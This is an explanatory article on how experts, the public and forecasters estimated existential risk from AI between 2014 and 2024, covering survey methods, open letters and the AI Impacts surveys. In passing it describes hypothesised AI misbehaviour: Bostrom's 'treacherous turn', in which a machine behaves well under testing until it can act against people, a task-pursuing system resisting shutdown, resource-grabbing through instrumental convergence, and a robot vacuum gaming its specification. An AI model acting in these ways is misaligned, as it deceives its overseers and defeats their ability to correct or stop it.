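# Expert and public opinion on existential risk from AI, 2014 to 2024, and how forecasters and markets priced it

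## What is being measured, and by what means

Existential risk from AI is the chance that artificial intelligence causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. In 2014, the idea was mostly confined to a few philosophers and technologists. By 2024, thousands of AI researchers had answered survey questions about it, executives had signed a public statement on it, pollsters had asked the public about it, and forecasters and traders had put probabilities on it. Estimates range from practically zero to near certainty, partly because people disagree about the future and partly because they were answering different questions, or the same question under very different conditions.

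The worry takes two main forms. People might turn extremely powerful AI into a weapon, or they might lose control of it (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a news explainer). The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the second, less familiar form in *Existential Risks* (2002). He imagined a machine far more intelligent than its makers that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and converts all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine does this because its makers gave it the wrong goal and enough power to pursue it, not out of malice.

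### What counts as doom

Bostrom's paper also supplied the definition of existential risk that most later writers start from: a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under the second half of that definition, a world in which people live on in comfort under AI systems that nobody can ever remove could count as an existential catastrophe, even though nobody died. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers about a similar idea, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

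Extinction is a narrower term, which ordinarily means that nobody is left. Forecasters need a threshold that someone could in principle check, so the organizers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, set it at fewer than 5,000 people alive. They defined a "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. A plague that killed a fifth of humanity in that time would be a catastrophe but not an existential one if civilization recovered completely, while an existential disaster such as a bloodless AI takeover would not count as a catastrophe. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, instead call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, whether or not they die, and recovery is possible.

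Estimates can depend heavily on whether the question is about catastrophe or extinction. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, and of extinction at 6%. Reporting the first figure as the chance of extinction would more than triple the estimate.

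The term p(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. It began as shorthand on an internet forum and spread widely in 2023. People rarely say what they mean by it. Some mean literal extinction, as Scribner points out, and others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists further readings: that AI kills us within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, or, if artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) ever arrives, shortly after it does.

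A reader's comment under King's essay shows how this goes wrong. Alice and Bob both think AI will very likely take control of the future away from people, and neither much expects it to kill everyone. Alice puts the chance of doom at 90% because she counts the loss of control, while Bob, who counts only everyone's death, says 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob thinks humanity will almost certainly stay in charge, when he expects it to lose control and accepts that for the sake of progress. The essay *Taboo P(doom)* describes the reverse case, in which two people give the same number, but one pictures machines stripping human bodies for their atoms and the other a slow loss of influence in which nobody dies.

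People can also give different values of p(doom) because they have different periods or conditions in mind. Suppose two people agree that AI carries a 0.2% chance of disaster in every year from now on. If one is thinking of the next decade and the other of the next century, they will answer 2% and 18%. The second figure is 18% because the chance of getting through a hundred such years is 0.998^100, or about 82%. Or suppose someone gives even odds that artificial general intelligence arrives this century, and a 20% chance of disaster if it does. That person's p(doom) is 20% given that it arrives and 10% overall. King advised dropping the term and naming the event, which seems right. The advice has not caught on, and journalists were still explaining p(doom) to their readers in September 2026.

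Even a well-specified number of this kind expresses a degree of confidence, because there are no past AI takeovers from which to work out a rate. Someone who says 5% finds the event about as believable as drawing the one marked card from a pack of twenty. Scribner quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who has offered such figures himself, as saying in August 2026 that anyone who does so is making a wild guess from gut feeling. The guesses may still be useful if the people who make them know something, but they are primarily evidence about opinion, and are evidence about the danger only as far as one trusts the judgment behind them.

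### What an answer costs the person who gives it

People have recorded their opinions in at least five ways, and the differences between these methods matter as much as differences in wording.

A researcher can answer a survey in a few minutes. The questionnaire behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) took twelve minutes, and Grace and colleagues offered respondents to their 2023 survey $50. Replies are confidential and nobody checks them later, so respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly. Surveys can show the spread of opinion across a profession, including the views of people who would never write an essay or sign a letter on the subject.

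Signing a public statement takes little time but puts some of the signer's reputation at stake, because colleagues, employers and reporters can hold them to it for years. A signature shows who will publicly endorse a particular statement. It usually doesn't include a probability, so readers can't tell from a list of names which signers think the risk is 1% and which think it is 50%.

Members of the public answer a poll question in a few seconds, often on a matter they have never considered, so their answers are poor evidence of how large the danger is. Polls are good evidence of how widespread a worry is and, when pollsters repeat the same question, of whether it is growing.

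A scored forecast takes much more work. Forecasters may spend many hours on their answers, and the organizers then compare those answers with events and reward accuracy. The result can be a considered probability from someone whose track record others can inspect. But a forecast about the year 2100 cannot be scored for decades, and a correct forecast of extinction can never be scored. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it had outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all of them short-term ones on topics such as AI benchmarks and renewable energy. People may also reason differently about distant events. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that months of discussion barely changed the views of either side in the argument about AI. They suggest that participants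 looked for confirming evidence as the risk of embarrassing feedback receded.

The last measure is a market price, which traders set by staking their own money. In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens. If the shares trade at ten cents, traders are behaving roughly as though the event had a 10% chance. This works tolerably well for elections but not for human extinction. Bostrom remarked in a footnote that betting on extinction is foolish because nobody could collect the winnings. Even to a trader who believes extinction has a 10% chance, the share is worth nothing, because it pays only if she is dead. She should sell it at any price above zero, and so should a trader who thinks the chance is one in a million. A low price on extinction is therefore very weak evidence of what traders believe.

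Extinction is hardest to forecast with the methods that carry the heaviest penalties for error. Methods that can easily cover it, such as surveys and polls, carry very little penalty. Play-money markets, bets in which one side pays in advance, and inferences from interest rates are attempts to get around this problem.

### Averages, wording and missing answers

A few high answers can raise the mean of a survey without changing the median. Suppose five people put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 60%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, and the mean, which is the sum divided by five, is 15.2%. If the highest answer were 100% instead of 60%, the mean would rise to 23.2% and the median would still be 5%.

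Real answers about AI are lopsided in this way. In 2023, Grace and colleagues put the question about extinction or disempowerment to 1,321 researchers, whose median answer was 5% and mean answer 16.2%. Both figures are accurate, so writers can quote the mean to alarm readers or the median to calm them. The median better describes a typical respondent, but because people like round numbers, it can stay at 5% for years while a good deal of opinion shifts on either side of it. The mean reflects those shifts, but a small and very worried minority can pull it upward.

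Neither average can correct a flaw in the question. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording, or by what precedes it, rather than by its substance. Grace and colleagues measured one by splitting their respondents at random. They asked half for the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability that it would happen by a given year. These are two ways of asking for the same belief. For machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the date with a 50% chance was 17 years away under the first wording and 34 under the second. Random splitting shows the size of the effect but not which wording produces the better answer, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know.

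The other standing problem is non-response bias, which arises when people who answer a survey differ, on what it asks about, from those who do not. A low response rate does not prove bias, but it leaves much room for it. If 15 of 100 researchers reply, and six of them put the risk at 10% or more, the share among all 100 could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 85 agree, to 91%, if all of them do. Grace and colleagues had a 15% response rate in 2023. They consider that normal for a survey of that size, and it probably is.

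Non-response could bias the results in either direction. Researchers who worry about AI may be keener to answer, while those who think the subject is silly may ignore the email. One conference speaker refused to take part in an early survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, calling it "such a biased questionnaire". To check whether non-respondents held different views, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random and urged them by personal email to respond, as they recount in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which they reposted in 2025. Three did. Their answers gave no evidence that non-respondents expected advanced AI later than respondents did, though three people are too few to settle much.

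Other surveys have compared the observable traits of respondents and non-respondents. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which reports the 2016 survey, used demographic data on 406 respondents and 399 non-respondents and ruled out a large bias from the traits it measured. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that its respondents had somewhat weaker citation records than non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities. These checks are useful, but they cannot show what non-respondents think about the risk, which matters most. Leaving the topic out of the invitation is a better protection, because people then decide whether to take part before they know the topic. The 2016 survey did this, and Grace and colleagues kept their 2023 invitation deliberately vague.

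Survey results might be heavily distorted when people take part because of the topic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records the answers of people who came to a talk on AI risk at Harvard. Before the talk, their median answer fell in the 40 to 60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. Self-selection very likely accounts for a good part of the gap, but it cannot explain all of it, because the organizers also changed the wording slightly, offered bands instead of free answers, and asked more than two years later.

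### Timeline, 2014 to 2024

- 2014: Bostrom publishes the book *Superintelligence*, and he and Müller report their survey of experts on the arrival and effects of advanced AI.
- January 2015: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter on keeping AI beneficial.
- 2016: The research group AI Impacts runs its first Expert Survey on Progress in AI.
- January 2017: Researchers and executives endorse the Asilomar principles for AI.
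- 2017: The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on the end of the world.
- 2018: Users of the forecasting site Metaculus begin to forecast global catastrophes, including one that AI causes.
- September to October 2019: A separate academic team surveys machine-learning researchers.
- Summer 2022: AI Impacts repeats its survey.
- June to October 2022: Specialists and experienced forecasters take part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.
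- 2022 to 2023: Users of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, trade on whether AI will wipe out humanity.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- January 2023: Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that interest rates show no sign of imminent transformative AI.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute's second well-known letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.
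- April 2023: The polling firm YouGov asks Americans whether they worry that AI will end the human race.
- May 2023: Hinton leaves Google and warns about AI; the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, publishes a one-sentence statement on extinction.
- October 2023: AI Impacts runs its third survey, with 2,778 respondents.
- 2024: AI Impacts runs its fourth survey.

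## The first survey, warnings and open letters, 2014 to 2017

Before 2014, few polls had asked computer scientists whether machines might take over, and the answers were mixed. In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of those who answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half thought the risk negligible and most of the rest thought it substantial. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of 123 voters thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought it would take more than fifty years. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* records both polls.

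The field's main professional society, the AAAI, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008 and 2009. The panel reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", as quoted in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). An intelligence explosion is a process in which machines keep improving their own design and soon far surpass human intelligence. Despite their doubts, the panelists wanted more research on it, and many researchers held roughly the same position for the next several years.

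### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent out their questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 and published a short account of the results in 2014. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Later surveys used the same term for a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is harder to build, so the forecast dates are not directly comparable.

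The questionnaire went to four groups:

- participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organized;
- participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence in December 2012, one organized and the other hosted by Müller and Bostrom;
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all published researchers;
- the 100 most cited living authors in AI, according to a Microsoft database.

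Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31%) replied. The median years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Assuming HLMI would exist, they gave a median 10% chance that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and a 75% chance within thirty. They also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

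| Group | Replies / invited | Median year for 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Mean chance, on balance bad | Mean chance, extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 / 88 | 2048 | 60% | 17% | 18% |
| General intelligence conferences | 72 / 111 | 2040 | 90% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 / 250 | 2050 | 55% | 13% | 6% |
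| Most cited authors | 29 / 100 | 2050 | 50% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 / 549 | 2040 | 75% | 13% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom summarized the answers to the last question as a chance of about one in three that the development turns out bad or extremely bad. The figure was 31%, of which only 18 points were for an existential catastrophe. Respondents gave 52% to the two good outcomes. The percentages for the five outcomes are means, not medians, and apply only if HLMI arrives.

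The overall figure depends heavily on the choice of groups. It pools all the replies, so groups with more replies count more, and 115 of the 170 replies came from the conferences. The general intelligence conferences supplied 42% of all replies, from people committed to the view that AI research should aim at general intelligence. They expected HLMI sooner than the other groups and gave the highest probability to catastrophe. If the four groups had counted equally, the mean for an existential catastrophe would have been 14%. For the Greek researchers and the most cited authors combined, it was about 7%. The 7% figure best reflects what technical AI researchers thought in 2013, though it rests on only 55 replies. Among the 29 most cited authors who replied, one person changing their answer from 0 to 100% would raise the group's mean by more than three percentage points.

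Enthusiasts for general AI may not explain the whole gap. Most people at the philosophy and theory conference did no technical work, and they were often critical of grand claims about progress. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the speaker who refused to take part in the survey, had given one of the keynotes. Yet those who replied put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 18%, more than twice the figure for the most cited authors. Perhaps people who work on the theory of AI had met the arguments for danger more often, or those who found the arguments silly stayed away.

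The invitation may have added to the skew. Müller and Bostrom signed it and told recipients that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, whose subtitle was "Paths, Dangers, Strategies". But they also pleaded for answers from anyone who thought the exercise "futile or misguided".

Respondents could tick "never" instead of naming a year, and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages. Seven people ticked it for the 50% question, and 28, or about one in six, did for the 90% question. Counting those answers as later than any date would push the 90% median beyond 2075.

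Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to gauge perceptions and were not offering well-founded predictions. People sometimes left out that caveat in public debate. In December 2014, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) began by citing a survey of "the world's top-cited living AI scientists". It said they "strongly expect" HLMI this century, a finding based on the 29 who had replied.

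### The book and the warnings of 2014

Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), argued that people might build a machine far more intelligent than themselves this century and be unable to control it, though he did not argue that this was about to happen. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very clever machine need not be wise or kind. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources, because these help with nearly everything. A superintelligent machine with a carelessly chosen goal would therefore have reason to take control of the Earth's resources, and humanity could die out as a result. Testing might not reveal the danger, because a machine too weak to get its way could behave well until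 nobody could stop it and only then act against people, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". This makes the argument hard to refute by observation, since a safe machine and a dangerous one that is waiting would both behave well. Bostrom compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas, except that humanity gets to make the first move.

The book became a New York Times bestseller, and Bill Gates strongly recommended it. The Financial Times reported that some AI experts accused Bostrom of alarmism. One Oxford academic who had worked with him said anonymously that runaway superintelligence would not rank among the top ten existential threats.

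Before the book appeared, Stephen Hawking published an article in *The Independent* on 1 May 2014 with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and that "it might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They complained that hardly anyone outside four small nonprofit institutes was doing serious research on the problem, and compared this to hearing that an alien civilization would arrive in a few decades and replying only that we would leave the lights on.

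Hawking made his best-known remark about AI on 2 December, when a BBC interviewer asked about the software he used to communicate. He said that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". He thought such a machine would redesign itself ever faster and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quotes Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time".

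Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in early August 2014 and added that people needed to be "super careful" with AI because it could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) dates the post 3 August, while Live Science (2014) gives 2 August. On 24 October, answering an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" and said that "we are summoning the demon". He also favored some regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level.

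These remarks are weaker as estimates than they sound. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote that Musk had given his warning "in no uncertain terms", but Musk had prefaced it with "If I were to guess" and said that the biggest threat was "probably" AI. He also ranked AI against other threats without saying how large the threat was. Hawking's "could" is compatible with a chance of 1% or 50%. Musk did not give numerical estimates until years later.

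### The open letter of January 2015

In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then less than a year old, brought AI researchers from universities and companies to San Juan, Puerto Rico, to meet economists, lawyers and philosophers. The organizers admitted no press, and participants agreed not to share one another's statements without permission. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists long sessions on the economy, on how and when someone might create human-level AI, and on law and ethics. Speakers at a fourth, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", included Bostrom and Musk.

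The open letter that came out of the meeting is short and mild. Its signatories observed that AI was progressing steadily and that its benefits could be huge, with the end of disease and poverty "not unfathomable". They recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They referred to the dangers only as "potential pitfalls". The letter does not contain the words "extinction", "existential" or "superintelligence", any probability, or any call to slow down.

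More than 70 researchers had signed the letter by 11 January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the total later passed 8,000. Prominent signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) include Hawking, Musk and Bostrom, the three founders of DeepMind, and the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, also signed. LeCun and Etzioni were among the best-known sceptics about existential risk, so a signature is weak evidence of what the signer thought of that risk. The signatures together do show that a large part of the field's leadership would publicly support safety research when it was presented as ordinary good engineering.

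The long-term worry appears in the research agenda attached to the letter. Russell and two co-authors drafted the agenda, which has the same title as the letter, with advice from people at the meeting. It divides the technical work into four problems. Verification concerns whether a system meets its specification, and validity whether that specification is right. Security concerns deliberate manipulation by outsiders, and control whether people can still fix a system once it is running. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible may dump its container and clean up the same dirt again and again, which is a failure of validity because the robot meets its specification perfectly but the specification is wrong.

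The second half of the agenda covers the same four problems, but assumes that AI becomes far more capable. Russell and colleagues noted that a system choosing the best actions for completing a task will tend to avoid being switched off, because it can't complete the task once it is off. They asked for research on designs without this tendency. They claimed only that few researchers would confidently call the chance of such capable AI negligible, and argued that this was enough to justify a modest investment, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. The comparison is partly fair, but insurance pays out after a fire, and nobody knew in 2015 whether research done decades ahead would be useful.

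Musk gave $10 million for such research on 15 January, with the Future of Life Institute to administer the grants.

### The Asilomar principles

Two years later the institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, and this time the participants named existential risk. The organizers compiled proposals from earlier reports, surveyed the attendees beforehand, revised the list, had small groups debate it at the meeting, and then polled everyone on each version. They kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported (Future of Life Institute, *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar*, 2017). About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,300 other people then signed the principles.

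Most of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) cover topics such as privacy, transparency and shared prosperity, but the last five concern the longer term. Under principle 21, risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", need planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Under principle 22, systems that improve or copy themselves need strict safety and control measures. The principles also warn against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, "there being no consensus" (principle 19).

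The expected impact of a risk is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in five and another who puts it at one in a billion can therefore both sign principle 21 and still disagree completely about how much to spend. This is probably part of why the principle passed so easily. It established that existential risk from AI was a respectable thing to plan for, which was new in a document backed by so many researchers, but it left the size of the risk open.

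At least one signatory, the University of Washington computer scientist Dan Weld, was uneasy about number 19. He agreed with it as a matter of scientific caution but thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He called that idea a distraction from nearer problems, and worried much more about job loss and terrorists who might use AI to kill.

### The sceptics

Other critics also argued that the danger was far off. Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer, wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI at any time in the next few hundred years. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Ng allowed that the problem might one day be real, but objected that nobody could do anything productive about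 it yet. Hawking and his co-authors had tried to answer this objection with their analogy of an alien civilization. Which comparison fits better depends on whether useful work can begin before anyone knows what the machines will look like, and neither side had much evidence about that in 2015.

A second objection was that machines would have no motive to harm anyone. LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, argued that drives such as self-preservation came from evolution and that machines would lack them unless engineers built them in. MacDonald, in *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?*, quotes an AI researcher who made the same argument and thought that nearly all real experts agreed. Etzioni made a related point about autonomy after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. GeekWire reported him saying that AlphaGo was "nothing more than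 a fancy calculator" and that his six-year-old son was more autonomous than any AI system. He thought jobs were a more serious concern.

Etzioni was right about AlphaGo, but Bostrom was writing about future machines. The argument about instincts is better because it covers those machines too, but it misses Bostrom and Russell's actual worry. They thought a machine would have reason to avoid being switched off, even without an instinct for survival, if it had a task and understood that being switched off would prevent the task from getting done. A sceptic could reply that engineers need not build machines that pursue goals so single-mindedly, and much of the later technical debate is about whether that is true.

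Sceptical and worried researchers were closer on practical matters than the quotations suggest. In 2015 the Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* answered one writer's list of sceptical researchers with a list of eminent worried ones. It also questioned whether such lists described the disagreement well, and the names on the open letter support that doubt.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply

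To find out what experts thought, Etzioni had the AAAI send a one-question survey in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for their long and significant records in the field. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

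He published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". *The Fearless Side of the Great Debate* (2017), an overview of the controversy, cited the article to support its claim that most mainstream AI researchers thought the fears were unfounded.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked about timing, not about a threat to humanity, and had then treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and therefore no threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and so was, in effect, counted as unworried. By the same reasoning, they wrote, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate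 change.

Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two surveys agreed about dates. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years for the chance of human-level AI to reach 50%, so one would expect most of Etzioni's respondents to put superintelligence even later. Bostrom thought the surveyed experts gave too little weight to late arrival. Etzioni also complained that pessimists overlook the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell replied that engineers who study nuclear meltdowns are not overlooking the benefits of cheap electricity.

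Their own use of numbers was open to criticism. They pointed out that more than half of the most cited authors who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. That group had only 29 people, and the 15% includes outcomes that are bad but not existential, which the group thought more likely (13%) than catastrophe (8%). They also joked that Etzioni could equally have written that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, but choosing "more than 25 years" from four options does not mean thinking it is certain to come. The two polls support only the conclusions that few leading researchers expected superintelligence before about 2040, and that the small number asked about catastrophe thought it unlikely but well short of impossible.

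Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologized for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and welcomed what he saw as agreement that scientists should judge statements about AI risk by data. That year AI Impacts asked a larger and less hand-picked group, researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, about extremely bad outcomes.

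## The repeated survey of AI researchers, 2016 to 2023

Katja Grace has led all four rounds of AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The survey is the usual source for news reports that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction. AI Impacts contacts researchers who recently published at leading AI venues, regardless of their views about the future, whereas Müller and Bostrom drew most of their answers from people at conferences about the theory and future of AI. ESPAI also repeats nearly all its questions, so readers can compare answers across years.

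### Who gets the survey

In 2016 and 2022, the invitations went to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, the two big machine-learning conferences. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 2022 round contacted only a random half of them, about 4,271 people, because another team was surveying the other half. For 2023, AI Impacts added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and found 18,459 working email addresses.

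| Round | Venues | Responses | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The new venues apparently did not bring in people with different opinions. Grace and colleagues separated the 2023 responses from the old and new venues and found that the two groups' HLMI dates were about three months apart.

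The 2023 invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, though recipients could have guessed that the survey covered it, because the email linked to earlier surveys and named some of the organizers and their affiliations. AI Impacts offered $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,003. So many more of those offered money replied that AI Impacts then offered it to everyone, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

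The complete questionnaire is too long for one person, so the software assigns questions at random. In 2023 roughly two-thirds of respondents estimated when HLMI, or machines able to do every task, would arrive. The others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, or "full automation of labor". Each person also estimated dates for four of 39 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. In 2022, AI Impacts asked people on the opening page for their "current best guesses".

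### The questions about extinction

Each respondent in 2023 received one of three versions of a question about extinction:

- The general version asks how likely "future AI advances" are to cause human extinction, or a disempowerment of humanity that is "similarly permanent and severe".
- The control version replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
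- The century version is the general version with the words "within the next 100 years" at the end. AI Impacts added it in 2023.

Half the respondents, chosen at random, got the general version and a quarter got each of the others.

Everyone also got a separate question about outcomes. Respondents were asked to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This is the only one of the four questions that AI Impacts asked in 2016.

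| Question | Year | Answers | Mean | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General version | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 5% | – |
| General version | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Control version | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 10% | – |
| Control version | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Century version | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |
| Outcomes: "extremely bad" | 2016 | – | 9% | 5% | – |
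| Outcomes: "extremely bad" | 2022 | 559 | 14% | 5% | 48% |
| Outcomes: "extremely bad" | 2023 | 2,704 | 9% | 5% | 38% |

Researchers disagree widely. The standard deviation of the 2023 answers to the general version was 23 percentage points, more than the mean. On the outcomes question, a quarter of respondents in 2022 gave "extremely bad" no chance, while one in ten in 2023 gave it at least 25%. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but about half of that group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

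The medians, 10% for the control version and 5% for the general one, exaggerate the difference between the two sets of answers. The share of people answering 10% or more was 51% for the control version and 47% for the general one. Because people favor round numbers, that small difference was enough to double the median. If about ten of the 661 people who saw the control version had answered 5% instead of 10%, the two medians would have been the same.

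The means differ by less, but the difference is harder to justify. Any extinction that follows from losing control of AI is also one caused by AI advances, so the control version is narrower and can't be more probable. Researchers still gave it a higher mean probability in both years. After the 2022 round, AI Impacts suggested that this was due to either chance or the representativeness heuristic, people's habit of finding a detailed story more likely because it is easier to picture. The gap in 2023 was 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is no longer a good explanation.

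The general version and the outcomes question show a bigger discrepancy. In 2023 the mean chance of extinction or disempowerment was 16%, while the mean chance of an "extremely bad" outcome was 9%. The second figure ought to be at least as high, because the question gives extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome and assumes that HLMI arrives. Perhaps people remember the other possibilities when they have to fill in five boxes that add up to 100%. Or perhaps some respondents count permanent disempowerment as merely "on balance bad". Grace and colleagues call the answers to the two questions close, which is true of the medians, but the means differ more between the questions than between survey years.

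The mean answer to the century version of the question is about nine-tenths of the mean for the general version, so respondents seem to place most of the danger within the next hundred years.

### Earlier dates, same median risk

The 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. In those fourteen months, OpenAI released ChatGPT and many researchers signed public statements about the dangers of AI. The median answer to every risk question that AI Impacts repeated stayed the same, although one might have expected it to rise, since an earlier arrival of HLMI leaves less time to make it safe.

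Rounding is part of the explanation. On the outcomes question in 2023, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. The median therefore falls among the fifth of respondents who answered 5% or slightly more. It would still have been 5% if another 7% of respondents had answered below 5%, or if another 11% had answered 10% or more.

Respondents became less worried on this question, though rounding hid the change. The share answering at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, its 2016 level.

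Some of that fall may not be real. Only 559 of the 738 people who started the 2022 survey answered the outcomes question, whereas nearly everyone did in 2023. If the other 179 had all answered zero, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6% instead of 14%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that people dropping out could account for much of the change. AI Impacts also changed the order of the questions between the two rounds. The general and control versions show no comparable drop, but the 2022 groups were so small that the survey could easily have missed a change of three points in either direction. None of the questions shows a clear rise in worry.

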